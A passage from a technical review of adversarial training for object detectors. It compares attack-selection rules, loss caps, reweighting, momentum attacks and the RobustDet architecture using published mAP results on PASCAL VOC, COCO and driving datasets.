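These gains in accuracy and resistance to natural corruption are only indirectly relevant to the conflict between classification and localization robustness, because an attack can be useful as data augmentation without making the detector more robust to attacks.

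### The same rule tested under attack

Xu, Chu and colleagues (2021) ran the missing test in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation*. They fine-tuned detectors on PASCAL VOC with several methods under one protocol, then attacked them with a budget of 8. Each cell below gives mAP on clean images and then under attack, again averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The scores under attack also average the results of attacks with one, two and four steps. GFLV1 and GFLV2 are one-stage detectors, here with ResNet backbones of 18 or 34 layers.

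| Training | GFLV1, 18 layers | GFLV2, 18 layers | GFLV2, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 49.4 / 5.9 | 50.1 / 7.2 | 53.9 / 8.5 |
| Summed loss | 48.8 / 10.3 | 48.7 / 10.4 | 53.1 / 13.7 |
| Worse of two | 49.0 / 10.5 | 48.7 / 10.7 | 53.4 / 14.4 |
| Det-AdvProp | 51.0 / 7.5 | 51.4 / 8.1 | 55.8 / 10.3 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, worse-of-two selection beats the summed loss by 0.2 to 0.7 points under attack, a gap small enough to be chance and far smaller than in Zhang and Wang's experiment. Xu and colleagues used a training step of 2 instead of 8 and mixed in clean images, so the smaller gap fits the idea that harsh one-step training caused much of the original difference.

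Det-AdvProp scores 2.0 to 2.7 points higher than worse-of-two selection on clean images and 2.6 to 4.1 points lower under attack. Both use the same selection rule, so the main difference is that Det-AdvProp keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and attacked images. It probably loses accuracy under attack because the finished detector normalizes attacked images with the clean statistics, a combination that did not occur in training. Separate statistics thus seem to protect accuracy on clean images partly by keeping some of the robustness in a branch that the finished detector does not use.

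Xu and colleagues' own method generates its attacks from the plain summed loss. It also adds a penalty that keeps the detector's features close to those of a copy trained on clean images, for both clean and attacked inputs. On these three detectors it scored 51.5, 52.2 and 56.1 on clean images and 11.0, 12.4 and 14.8 under attack, all higher than the scores for worse-of-two selection. Training on summed-loss attacks can apparently still give good results if the rest of the training is right.

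### Objectness as a third candidate

Choi and Tian extended the list of candidates to include attacks on objectness, the most damaging of YOLOv4's three losses to attack. Their training program crafts a one-step attack for each loss and keeps

$$x' = \arg\max_{z \,\in\, \{x_{obj},\; x_{loc},\; x_{cls}\}} L(z)$$

where *L* is the total loss. It then minimizes $L(x) + L(x')$, so clean images count as much as attacked ones.

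Training ran for 50 epochs on two driving datasets. KITTI has 7,481 labelled images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and half of those images were set aside for validation. The COCO traffic set has eight classes, including traffic lights and stop signs, with 71,536 training images and 3,028 test images. The table gives mAP at the 0.5 threshold under ten-step attacks with a budget of 4.

| Training attack | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO traffic, objectness attack | COCO traffic, total-loss attack |
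|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two | 36.1 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| Worst of three | 42.3 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| Objectness only | 49.4 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 32.7 |

Adding the objectness candidate gains about 6 points on KITTI and 0.4 to 1.5 points on the COCO images. But on KITTI, training on the objectness attack alone does another 7 points better than choosing among the three attacks, and it requires crafting only a third as many attacks.

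Choi and Tian attribute both results to misaligned gradients, which they infer from their t-SNE map, where the objectness attacks lie between the other two kinds. They argue that if the misalignment is worse on KITTI, training on objectness attacks alone may be best there.

A simpler explanation for the KITTI result is that both tests favour a detector trained on objectness attacks. Choi and Tian tested the hardened detectors only under objectness attacks and total-loss attacks, which do nearly the same damage to YOLOv4. Lébé and colleagues note that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, which may limit how well it transfers to others. Showing that objectness training eases a conflict between classification and localization would require testing it under $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ and finding that both kinds of robustness improve. But if the simpler explanation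 is right, objectness-only training should also win on the COCO images, and there it is no better than worse-of-two selection.

On KITTI, the detector trained with the three-way rule and the one trained on the objectness attack alone differ by 7 points. If the objectness attack had nearly always given the highest total loss, the rule would have amounted to training on objectness alone, and the two detectors would have scored about the same. So either the rule often picked one of the other attacks, or scores vary a lot between training runs. Counting how often the rule picked each attack would show which explanation is right.

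An observation by Chen, Xie and colleagues also supports the emphasis on objectness. When their attacks assigned wrong labels only to the default boxes that cover objects, the resulting detector performed almost the same as one with ordinary training, even at a budget of 5. The useful attacks were those that could also turn background into objects.

*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested worse-of-two selection and its own version of Choi and Tian's objectness training against latency attacks, which fill an image with thousands of phantom objects so that non-maximum suppression takes too long to run in real time. Across 27 combinations of three YOLO models, three datasets and three attacks, worse-of-two selection had the higher mAP in 18 and objectness training in 9. This is surprising, because latency attacks work by raising objectness scores, and it suggests that the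 large gain from objectness training on KITTI doesn't generalize.

Wang and colleagues got better results by changing which part of the image is attacked. Their method attacks only the objectness loss and removes the perturbation from the objects, leaving it only on the background, where phantom objects appear most easily. It had the highest mAP of the three defenses in all 27 combinations and on clean images. For YOLOv5s on PASCAL VOC, its clean score was 68.9, compared with 57.7 for worse-of-two selection and 73.3 with no defense. Under the Phantom Sponge attack, the scores were 61.3, 54.7 and 7.5, respectively. Wang and colleagues designed the method for latency attacks and tested it only on those.

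### Limits on each task's influence

*Accurate and Robust Object Detection via Selective Adversarial Learning With Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a limit on each task to address magnitude imbalance, which none of the rules so far deals with directly.

Their method starts from a single formula that covers attacks on the different task losses, which makes the attacked images more diverse. It selects among these images by a comparison within each batch, and like Det-AdvProp it has two sets of batch normalization statistics. Its constraint, a set of "task-aware ratio thresholds", controls how much each task's loss can influence learning, to stop one overwhelming loss from degrading the detector.

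Chen, Li and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, and on corrupted versions of both. These tests again measure accuracy and robustness to natural corruption, so they don't show whether the thresholds improve resistance to attacks. The design is still interesting because it is based on a diagnosis about the relative size of the task losses. Opposed gradient directions would need a different remedy, because capping a loss's influence shortens its gradient without changing its direction.

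### Fixing the attack in advance, or mixing several

Two papers from 2026 choose attacks without a comparison for each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) trained detectors on single attacks and on mixtures. The most robust detectors came from training on a mixture of attacks with large perturbations and different aims, some spatial (aimed at the boxes) and some semantic (aimed at the labels).

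That result supports the explanation that worse-of-two selection works because it varies the attacks, since a mixture also varies them but doesn't compare losses. It also counts against a severe trade-off, in which training on both kinds of attack would produce a detector that is a poor compromise. The evidence is indirect, however, because Winter and colleagues used published attacks that, unlike $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$, differ in more than their target.

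*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) chooses the attack in advance, based on the threat it defends against. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a detector mislabel or miss an object. To remove it, the method fine-tunes the detector on images crafted to raise only the classification loss, averaged over the predictions that match one target object. The paper argues that attacking the full loss "unnecessarily perturbs localisation" and adds noise from other objects and the background. This argument would hold even if the classification and localization gradients agreed perfectly, because using part of the perturbation budget to move boxes does not help expose a backdoor that changes labels.

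### Cost, and what each experiment isolates

The rules require different numbers of attacks to be generated per image, and some of the experiments testing them isolate the effect of each design choice better than others.

| Rule | Attacks crafted per image | Attacked images used for training | What its experiments isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-AdvProp | 2 | 1 | Selection, compared with single-loss and summed-loss attacks |
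| Det-AdvProp with three sets of statistics | 2 | 2 | No single factor, since the statistics and the number of images both change |
| Worst of three | 3 | 1 | The addition of an objectness candidate |
| Objectness only | 1 | 1 | The removal of selection |
| Objectness on the background only | 1 | 1 | The area that the perturbation covers |

Comparisons between rows are uneven because extra candidates require extra computation. Three one-step attacks need three input gradients, plus a run of the detector on each result to compare them. With the same three gradients, a summed-loss attack could take three smaller steps, or start from three random points and keep the best result. The extra steps would probably change little at Det-AdvProp's budget of 1, but they might matter at Choi and Tian's budget of 4, and the summed-loss detector in their comparison had only a single step. On the COCO images,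 the three-way rule beat that detector by just 0.2 points under both attacks, and the lead could easily disappear if both used equal computation.

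## Clipping and reweighting the two losses

If the plain summed-loss attack fails because one loss dominates, a simple fix is to keep the sum but limit or rescale the two losses. This needs only one attack per image and no selection. Chen and colleagues cap each loss. *Adversarial Training for Object Detection Based on Momentum Acceleration and Task Balancing* (Long and colleagues, 2026; in Chinese, title translated) uses adaptive weights instead.

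### How a cap redirects an attack

Chen and colleagues call their method task-oriented adversarial training (TOAT). It replaces each loss with a version that can't exceed a threshold β, then crafts one attack on the sum:

$$\hat{L}_{cls} = \min\{L_{cls},\, \beta_{cls}\}, \qquad \hat{L}_{loc} = \min\{L_{loc},\, \beta_{loc}\}, \qquad x' = \arg\max_{z \in S_x} \left(\hat{L}_{cls}(z) + \hat{L}_{loc}(z)\right)$$

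Once a loss passes its cap, its capped version is constant and has zero gradient, so the attack uses only the gradient of the other loss. If both losses pass their caps, the attack stops.

The argument for capping the losses is that neither has an upper limit. Lowering the true class's probability from 1 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the cross-entropy and usually ruins the detection. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds another 2.3 but does little more harm. An attack that maximizes the plain sum of the two losses can therefore use its allowed perturbation on labels that are already wrong, without moving the boxes.

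The four-pixel example shows the effect of capping the losses. Its input gradients were (4, −3, 2, 1) for classification and (1, 2, −1, 1) for localization, with a budget of 1. Suppose the classification loss starts at 2 and the localization loss at 1, and the attacker takes ten signed steps of size 0.2. Without caps, the attack ends with a classification loss of 12 and a localization loss of 0. With both caps at 4.5, the classification loss reaches 6 after two steps, and the attacker switches to localization. The attacker returns to classification whenever the classification loss drops below its cap, and the attack ends with a classification loss of 5.0 and a localization loss of 4.2. The total is 9.2 instead of 12, but the perturbation harms both tasks.

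The cap changed the direction of the attack only at the second and third pixels, where the two gradients have opposite signs. In any signed step, magnitude imbalance can distort the attack only at such pixels, because where both gradients have the same sign, their sum has that sign too, whichever is larger. This distortion doesn't require a gradient conflict, since gradients with a clearly positive inner product can still differ in sign at many pixels.

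Chen and colleagues write the min-max problem so that the outer step, which trains the detector, also minimizes the capped losses. Taken literally, this means that an image whose losses exceed both caps would contribute nothing to the weight update, although it is one of the images on which the detector does worst. Their algorithm for a later variant avoids this problem by capping only the attack and updating the weights on the ordinary loss.

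### The threshold study

Chen and colleagues trained SSD with a batch-normalized VGG16 backbone on PASCAL VOC, using nine settings of the two caps. The table gives mAP on clean images and under ten-step attacks with a budget of 8. The last row is their own worse-of-two model.

| Cap on classification | Cap on localization | Clean | $A_{cls}$ | $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
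| 2 | 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 52.9 | 22.6 | 30.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 46.7 | 20.4 | 31.6 |
| Worse of two | | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 |

Without caps, the summed loss trails worse-of-two selection by 4.8 points under $A_{cls}$ and 4.1 under $A_{loc}$. Capping both losses at 6 closes 4.5 points of the first gap and 2.4 of the second, but lowers the score on clean images by 3.9 points. Capping classification at 2 and localization at 6 beats worse-of-two selection under $A_{cls}$ and is 6.3 points better on clean images, but does slightly worse under $A_{loc}$ than using no caps.

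Capping the losses therefore gives much of the advantage of worse-of-two selection without selecting between them. A cap limits only the size of each loss, so an imbalance in magnitude between the two may explain why the plain sum gives weak results.

The table does not fully fit that explanation. The three detectors with a classification cap of 2 have the three lowest scores under $A_{loc}$, between 29.2 and 30.2, even though a low classification cap turns more of the attack towards localization and so should train the detector more against $A_{loc}$. They also have the three highest scores on clean images. The localization cap is not responsible for their low $A_{loc}$ scores, because the detector with the best score under $A_{loc}$, 33.7, has a localization cap of only 2.

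Zhang and Wang's single-attack detectors showed the same pattern, which suggests that training on classification attacks improves robustness to localization attacks more than training on localization attacks does.

Under ten-step attacks, caps of 4 score 3.0 points higher than caps of 2 against $A_{loc}$, and the two settings differ by 0.1 against $A_{cls}$. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that caps of 2 protect better against localization attacks and caps of 4 against classification attacks. The claim about localization does hold for one-step attacks, where caps of 2 score 40.8 and caps of 4 score 39.6.

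If the two kinds of robustness competed, settings that do well under one attack would tend to do badly under the other. Across the nine settings, the correlation between the scores under $A_{cls}$ and $A_{loc}$ is about 0.02. Nine detectors are too few to exclude a mild trade-off, but there is no sign of a strong one.

The clean score falls steadily from 53.5 with caps of 2 to 34.3 with caps of 8, then rises to 46.9 with no cap. The result with caps of 8 is hard to explain, because fewer images reach a higher cap, so raising the caps should bring the results closer to those of the uncapped detector. The detector with caps of 8 also scores higher under a one-step localization attack, at 38.9, than on clean images. Some training runs may have converged badly. Chen and colleagues give one score per setting, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between any two rows is chance.

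They also compared the settings on the VOC test set before adopting caps of 6 for their other experiments. Choosing a setting by its test scores tends to make it look better than it is, although caps of 6 were not best in every column.

A cap in absolute units may also need retuning for each architecture, because a threshold of 6 has a different effect on a detector whose losses have another scale. Chen, Li and colleagues use ratio thresholds, which might transfer more easily if they respond to the relative size of the losses. They report that their method works with various detectors and adds no parameters or running time to the trained detector.

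### What the gap to worse-of-two selection can't settle

Chen and colleagues trained their worse-of-two model with free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times, four in this case. Each repetition updates both the perturbation and the weights, and the next repetition starts from the updated perturbation. This saves computation, but the detector trains on attacks at different stages of completion, many of them weaker than a full ten-step attack.

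On MS-COCO, worse-of-two selection scored 24.2 on clean images with free adversarial training and 19.0 with ordinary adversarial training. Under ten-step $A_{cls}$ it scored 13.0 and 11.0, and under $A_{loc}$ the scores were nearly equal, at 13.4 and 13.5. So the free-training shortcut alone can add 2 points under $A_{cls}$ and 5 on clean images. Chen and colleagues describe TOAT only as PGD-based, so the two methods may not both have used the shortcut. If they didn't, part of the gap on VOC may come from the shortcut rather than from how each method treats the two losses.

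Gradient conflict also remains a possible explanation. Once a loss exceeds its cap, it stops influencing the attack, which removes both any opposition between the gradients and any imbalance in their size. A cap would therefore help whether the problem is conflict or imbalance. In the four-pixel example, the capped attack raises the localization loss by following the localization gradient alone for several steps, as $A_{loc}$ does. Rescaling the two input gradients to equal length would better separate the two explanations, because both gradients would stay active and keep their directions.

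The caps also change how strong the training attacks are. An attack that stops when both losses reach 2 is weaker than one that continues to 8, and the clean scores of 53.5 and 34.3 are consistent with this. Training on stronger attacks tends to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy in any network, including an image classifier with only one loss, so this tradeoff may explain some of the differences in the table.

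### Capping each object separately

A cap on the loss of a whole image can stop the attack before every object is misclassified. Suppose that an image has two matched boxes, leaving the background aside. The detector already misclassifies the first object, with a cross-entropy of 12, but still classifies the second correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.5, or a probability of about 0.61. The average is 6.25, which is above a cap of 6, so the attack on classification stops while the second object is still classified correctly.

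Chen and colleagues' object-wise variant caps the classification and localization losses of each object separately, again at 6. Once the first box's losses reach the cap, they stay constant, and the attack can increase the losses of the second. A class-wise variant also averages the capped losses within each class, as their class-wise attack does. Both variants still maximize a sum of the two task losses.

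| Training attack | VOC clean | VOC $A_{cls}$ | VOC $A_{loc}$ | COCO clean | COCO $A_{cls}$ | COCO $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two, free training | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Sum, caps per image | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Sum, caps per object | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Sum, caps per object and averages per class | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

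On VOC, both variants beat worse-of-two selection in every column, and also under one-step attacks, DAG and the class-wise attack. On COCO, where images are more crowded, per-object caps alone are not enough to beat worse-of-two selection under $A_{cls}$. Averaging within classes adds 4.2 points under that attack and puts the summed loss ahead of worse-of-two selection under both attacks, with a clean score only half a point lower.

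This is some of the best evidence that researchers can train a robust detector on a joint attack. A better balance between objects was enough to overtake worse-of-two selection, which should not have happened if opposed gradients made summed-loss attacks unsuitable for training. The results also suggest that the imbalance between objects matters at least as much as the one between tasks. On VOC, applying the caps per object instead of per image gained 8.8 points on clean images and 3.8 under $A_{loc}$. No experiment here balances the objects while leaving the two tasks unbalanced, so the exact contribution of each imbalance is unknown.

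Chen and colleagues also used two ten-step attacks at test time, the joint attack with per-object caps and worse-of-two selection. Their two hardened detectors scored 22.9 and 22.4 mAP under the joint attack, and 22.5 and 22.0 under worse-of-two selection. The joint-attack scores are identical to those under $A_{cls}$ alone, so adding the localization loss did not lower mAP further, even with caps to keep classification from dominating. One possible reason is that the classification attack was already spoiling nearly every detection that a localization attack could have.

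### Adaptive weights and a better attack

Unlike a cap, a weight keeps both losses active. Fixed weights can become unsuitable as training changes the relative size of the losses, which is the usual argument for adaptive weights. If the weights also enter the training loss, they affect both how the program crafts each image and what the detector learns from it.

Long and colleagues combine adaptive weights with a change to the attack itself, Nesterov momentum. Plain PGD computes a gradient, takes a step and forgets the gradient. A momentum method keeps a running direction *v* with contributions from earlier steps. In Nesterov's version, the program first looks ahead to where that direction is leading and takes the gradient there:

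$$v^{t+1} = \mu v^t + \nabla_x L(x^t + \mu v^t)$$

with μ a number below 1 that controls how quickly old gradients fade. Looking ahead helps the attack correct its course before it overshoots. For smooth convex problems, Yurii Nesterov proved in 1983 that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*² after *k* steps, whereas the standard guarantee for plain gradient descent is proportional to 1/*k*. Long and colleagues derive a matching rate for their method. A detector's loss is not a convex or concave function of the pixels, however, so the practical benefit has to come from experiments.

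The ablations switch momentum and a component labeled LR on and off. LR must be the loss reweighting, since the method has no other component. The table compares the mAP of detectors trained with and without reweighting, using ten or twenty attack steps.

| Dataset | Attack used in training | $A_{cls}$, no reweighting | $A_{cls}$, reweighting | $A_{loc}$, no reweighting | $A_{loc}$, reweighting |
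|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | PGD, 10 steps | 39.44 | 48.54 | 47.03 | 51.12 |
| VOC | PGD, 20 steps | 43.72 | 49.43 | 50.53 | 51.92 |
| VOC | Momentum, 10 steps | 42.19 | 41.55 | 55.52 | 55.27 |
| VOC | Momentum, 20 steps | 44.70 | 49.84 | 56.61 | 60.47 |
| COCO | PGD, 10 steps | 1.85 | 1.79 | 8.09 | 7.98 |
| COCO | PGD, 20 steps | 6.96 | 11.05 | 11.88 | 13.71 |
| COCO | Momentum, 10 steps | 13.46 | 16.31 | 20.81 | 20.46 |
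| COCO | Momentum, 20 steps | 16.50 | 15.34 | 22.24 | 20.23 |

Reweighting improves both scores in four of the eight pairs and lowers both in three. In the remaining pair, it gains 2.85 points under $A_{cls}$ and loses 0.35 under $A_{loc}$. The gains are larger than the losses. With ten PGD steps on VOC, reweighting adds 9.1 points under $A_{cls}$ and 4.1 under $A_{loc}$, while the largest loss in the table is 2.0. Clean accuracy changes by no more than 0.8 points in any pair.

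Reweighting also adds little training time. With ten PGD steps on VOC, it lengthened training from 1,165 to 1,167 minutes, and it didn't add much more than 3% in any pair. Doubling the number of PGD steps doubled the training time and gained only 4.3 points under $A_{cls}$, less than half as much as reweighting.

The benefit is erratic, though. On VOC, reweighting gains 9.1 points with ten plain steps, loses 0.6 with ten momentum steps, and gains 5.1 with twenty momentum steps. If the weights simply corrected a fixed imbalance, the gains should be similar, because the two task losses and their scales are the same in all three cases. Chance variation between training runs could explain some of the differences. Reweighting might also partly compensate for an attack that has not converged, but then it should have helped least with twenty momentum steps.

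The first COCO pair is uninformative for another reason. After training with ten PGD steps, the detector scored 40.64 mAP on clean images and 1.85 under $A_{cls}$. It had gained almost no robustness to classification attacks, so there was little robustness for better loss weights to redistribute.

In seven of the eight pairs, reweighting moved both scores in the same direction. If the two kinds of robustness competed, changing the weights should typically have raised one score and lowered the other. The evidence is limited because both scores are mAP, so a generally better or worse detector will tend to score higher or lower on both. Even so, the ablations offer little support for a robustness trade-off.

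Momentum had the more consistent effect. It raised the score under $A_{loc}$ by 4 to 13 points in all eight comparisons between otherwise identical methods. Under $A_{cls}$ it raised the score in seven, but lowered it by 7.0 points with ten steps and reweighting on VOC. On COCO, momentum with ten steps took half the training time of PGD with twenty and scored higher under both attacks, with 13.46 against 6.96 under $A_{cls}$ and 20.81 against 11.88 under $A_{loc}$. The highest COCO scores under both attacks came from momentum with twenty steps and no reweighting.

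On VOC, momentum raised the score under $A_{loc}$ by an average of 6.8 points over the four comparisons and lowered the score under $A_{cls}$ by an average of 0.7. This fits the suggestion that crude attacks exploit the localization loss poorly. If so, training with a better attack would improve localization robustness without any change in the balance between the losses. But on COCO, momentum helped about equally against both attacks, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

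These scores aren't comparable with those of the hardened SSDs. Long and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors score 76.4 to 77.2 mAP on clean VOC images, about the same as an SSD without adversarial training, whereas Chen and colleagues' hardened models score 34.3 to 53.5. A different base network, a milder training attack or the inclusion of clean images in training could each explain much of that difference. The difference doesn't affect comparisons within the table.

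### A joint attack on labels, boxes and confidence

In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to solve "multi-task optimization conflicts", among other problems. Their detectors work on aerial and satellite images and output a class, a box and a confidence score. They craft the training attacks with a loss that covers all three outputs. They also use a class-aware loss that balances robustness across object categories.

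They tested the method on PASCAL VOC and on DIOR, a remote sensing dataset. They report substantial gains in mAP under PGD attacks, high accuracy on clean images, and better resistance to attacks whether or not the attacker knows the network's weights.

The joint attack is an odd remedy for conflicting gradients, because it maximizes several losses together, which Zhang and Wang advised against because of that conflict. If such an attack makes a detector substantially more robust, the conflict can't be severe enough to ruin the attack. The class-aware loss could also be responsible for much of the gain, as averaging within classes was for Chen and colleagues on COCO. Ci and colleagues would need to train with the joint attack alone and with the class balancing alone to show which problem they had solved.

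Confidence may matter more than either of the other outputs. In Choi and Tian's experiments on YOLOv4, attacking the objectness score, which is similar to confidence, caused nearly all the damage, so a joint attack that includes confidence may behave mostly like an attack on confidence. Remote sensing would be a useful place to check this because its objects are often only a few pixels across. Localization was slightly weaker than classification on Lébé and colleagues' runway images, so weights or caps tuned on VOC, which has larger objects, could easily be wrong for remote sensing.

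## Whether the main conflict is between clean and attacked images

Dong and colleagues argue instead that hardened detectors are weak because learning from clean images interferes with learning from attacked ones, whichever loss the attack targets. They start by comparing detectors with image classifiers, which usually lose only a little clean accuracy when hardened. On PASCAL VOC, worse-of-two selection lowers an SSD's clean mAP by almost 30 points and still leaves it only moderately robust.

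The loss of precision on clean images varies a lot between classes. In Dong and colleagues' own copy of the worse-of-two detector, average precision on clean images fell by 14 points for cars and by 45 for cows. Averaged over classes, the copy scores 48.4 on clean images, 31.0 under $A_{cls}$ and 32.4 under $A_{loc}$. All three are within 2 points of Zhang and Wang's scores, so the 2019 result for worse-of-two selection seems to replicate.

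### The loss-change test

To look for interference directly, Dong and colleagues took a detector trained with worse-of-two selection and ran this procedure 3,000 times:

1. Pick two batches of images at random and record the detector's loss on the second.
2. Train the detector for five steps on the first batch.
3. Record the loss on the second batch again.

When both batches were clean, training on the first usually lowered the loss on the second. When one was clean and the other attacked, training on the first usually raised the loss on the second. Training on attacked images hurt performance on clean images more than the reverse.

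The evidence is stronger because Dong and colleagues crafted the attacked images before the five training steps. Those images were probably not the worst case for the new weights, so a fresh attack would have shown an even larger rise after training on clean images.

However, they do not report a run with two attacked batches. Five steps on one small batch can overfit it and raise the loss on other images of the same kind, especially if the detector has already converged on that kind. A detector trained only on attacked images, as in Zhang and Wang's procedure, still has a lot to learn from clean ones, which would explain why the loss fell when both batches were clean. If training on one attacked batch also raises the loss on another, the test measures convergence more than conflict.

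The asymmetry also needs explaining, because the two effects should be equal to first order. A small step on either clean or attacked images changes the loss on the other by the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. If steps on one kind of image do more harm, the five steps must have gone beyond the range where this approximation holds.

### Gradient entanglement

Dong and colleagues also compared the weight gradients on the two kinds of image. They define the entanglement of gradient $g_1$ with gradient $g_2$ as

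$$R = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}$$

and compute it for each convolutional layer, with the clean gradient as $g_1$ and the attacked gradient as $g_2$.

Suppose a layer has two weights, with a clean gradient of (6, 2) and an attacked gradient of (1, −1). Their inner product is 4 and the squared length of the attacked gradient is 2, so the entanglement is 4/2 = 2. If the gradients swap roles, the divisor becomes 40 and the entanglement falls to 4/40 = 0.1, but the cosine is 0.45 either way.

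Entanglement compares how a small training step on clean images and one on attacked images, at the same learning rate, change the attacked loss. If entanglement is 2, the clean-image step lowers that loss twice as much as the attacked-image step does. If it is negative, the clean-image step raises the loss.

In the adversarially trained SSD, entanglement was high overall and negative for some images in the first few layers. Dong and colleagues treat both findings as signs of interference. They reason that a well-trained robust detector has already learned the features that clean and attacked images share. Anything it still has to learn should be specific to one kind of image, so the gradients from clean and attacked images should be nearly orthogonal.

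A high positive value means that the gradients on clean and attacked images agree, so a small step on either kind of image helps both. Only negative values indicate conflict in the usual sense. A high value may also just reflect a small gradient on attacked images, as one would expect from a detector trained mostly on them.

The early layers could still have a large effect despite being few. The inner product for the whole network is the sum of each layer's entanglement times the squared length of its attacked gradient. If one early layer has an entanglement of −0.5 and a squared length of 10, it contributes −5. Four later layers, each with an entanglement of 0.8 and a squared length of 1, contribute only 3.2 in total. The sum is −1.8, so the network as a whole has a conflict although four of its five layers do not. This could explain why the losses rise even though entanglement is mostly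 positive, but checking it requires the gradient lengths as well as the entanglement values.

### RobustDet

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to let the detector process clean and attacked images with different weights. In their detector, RobustDet, a discriminator first examines the image and outputs *M* probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$. Each modified convolutional layer stores *M* kernels and applies their weighted average:

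$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \, \theta_i$$

A separate loss trains the discriminator to give similar outputs for two clean images or two attacked images, and outputs that differ by at least a set margin for a clean image and an attacked one.

An optional reconstruction term is applied to the features halfway through the backbone. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and draws a random sample from that distribution. A decoder is trained to rebuild the clean image from the sample, even if the input was attacked. This pushes the clean and attacked versions of an image towards the same features. At test time, the detector uses the predicted means instead of random samples.

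| Detector | VOC clean | VOC $A_{cls}$ | VOC $A_{loc}$ | COCO clean | COCO $A_{cls}$ | COCO $A_{loc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, clean training | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| SSD, worse of two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

On VOC, RobustDet loses only about 2 points on clean images and scores more than 12 points higher than worse-of-two selection under either attack. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they built RobustDet on other detectors. With Faster R-CNN, it scored 67.9 on clean images, 26.5 under $A_{cls}$ and 38.0 under $A_{loc}$, while worse-of-two selection scored 53.7, 8.8 and 16.1.

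Reconstruction adds about 4 points under attack on VOC and slightly lowers every score on COCO. Dong and colleagues suggest that the backbone lacks the capacity to reconstruct COCO's many object classes. They tested this on a subset of COCO containing only the 20 VOC classes, where reconstruction raised the score by 0.8 points under $A_{cls}$ and 0.6 under $A_{loc}$ but lowered it by 1.6 on clean images. This is weak support for their explanation, since the detector without reconstruction scored only 13.3 on clean images in that subset.

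RobustDet's robustness is doubtful, because Li and colleagues later reduced its score to 0.7 under $A_{cls}$ and 3.9 under $A_{loc}$ just by using smaller attack steps.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Even taken at face value, the scores would not prove that interference between clean and attacked images was the main problem.

The baseline was trained differently from RobustDet. Zhang and Wang trained from random weights on one-step attacks, with no clean images. RobustDet starts from an SSD that already scores 77.4 on clean images and trains on both clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues' worse-of-two SSD, which also started from a clean-trained detector, scored 55.3 on clean images, so the starting point may account for about 7 of the 27 points between the baseline's 48.0 and RobustDet's 75.4. Including clean images probably matters too. Xu and colleagues trained detectors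 with worse-of-two selection on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and these lost at most 1.4 points on clean images with a single set of weights. However, the attacks were milder and the detectors gained less robustness.

RobustDet also has more weights, and the extra capacity may help by itself. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that adversarially trained classifiers benefit much more from added depth than ordinary ones do. But *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that a classifier can do well on both clean and attacked images when only the scales and offsets of its normalization layers, a tiny share of its weights, differ between the two. Giving SSD only separate scales and offsets would be a simple way to test whether RobustDet needs all its extra kernels.

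Dong and colleagues repeated both of their tests on RobustDet. Training on either clean or attacked images changed the loss on the other kind by less than 0.1 on average, and the gradients were almost orthogonal. But RobustDet's design nearly guarantees this. Suppose two kernels have weights of 0.95 and 0.05 for clean images, and the reverse for attacked ones. Each kernel's gradient is scaled by its weight, so the inner product of the clean and attacked gradients shrinks to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of what a single shared kernel would have. It shrinks by the same factor whether the gradients conflicted or agreed. The tests therefore confirm that the discriminator separates the two kinds of image, but they don't show that a lack of separation held other detectors back.

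The discriminator also gives attackers a new target. If an attacked image looks clean to the discriminator, the detector applies the wrong kernels, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge would be a disaster for the detector. Training the discriminator with the margin is meant to prevent this. Without the margin, RobustDet's score under $A_{cls}$ fell from 41.5 to 37.3.

### Interference without opposed gradients

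Clean and attacked images can also interfere through batch normalization. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* found that removing clean images from the training data raised the robustness of classifiers with batch normalization by 18.3%. It attributes this to batch normalization mixing the statistics of the two kinds of image. Keeping separate statistics for each kind, as Det-AdvProp does, made these classifiers much more robust. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that choosing the right statistics at test time requires knowing whether an image is clean or attacked. RobustDet's discriminator supplies that information for its kernels.

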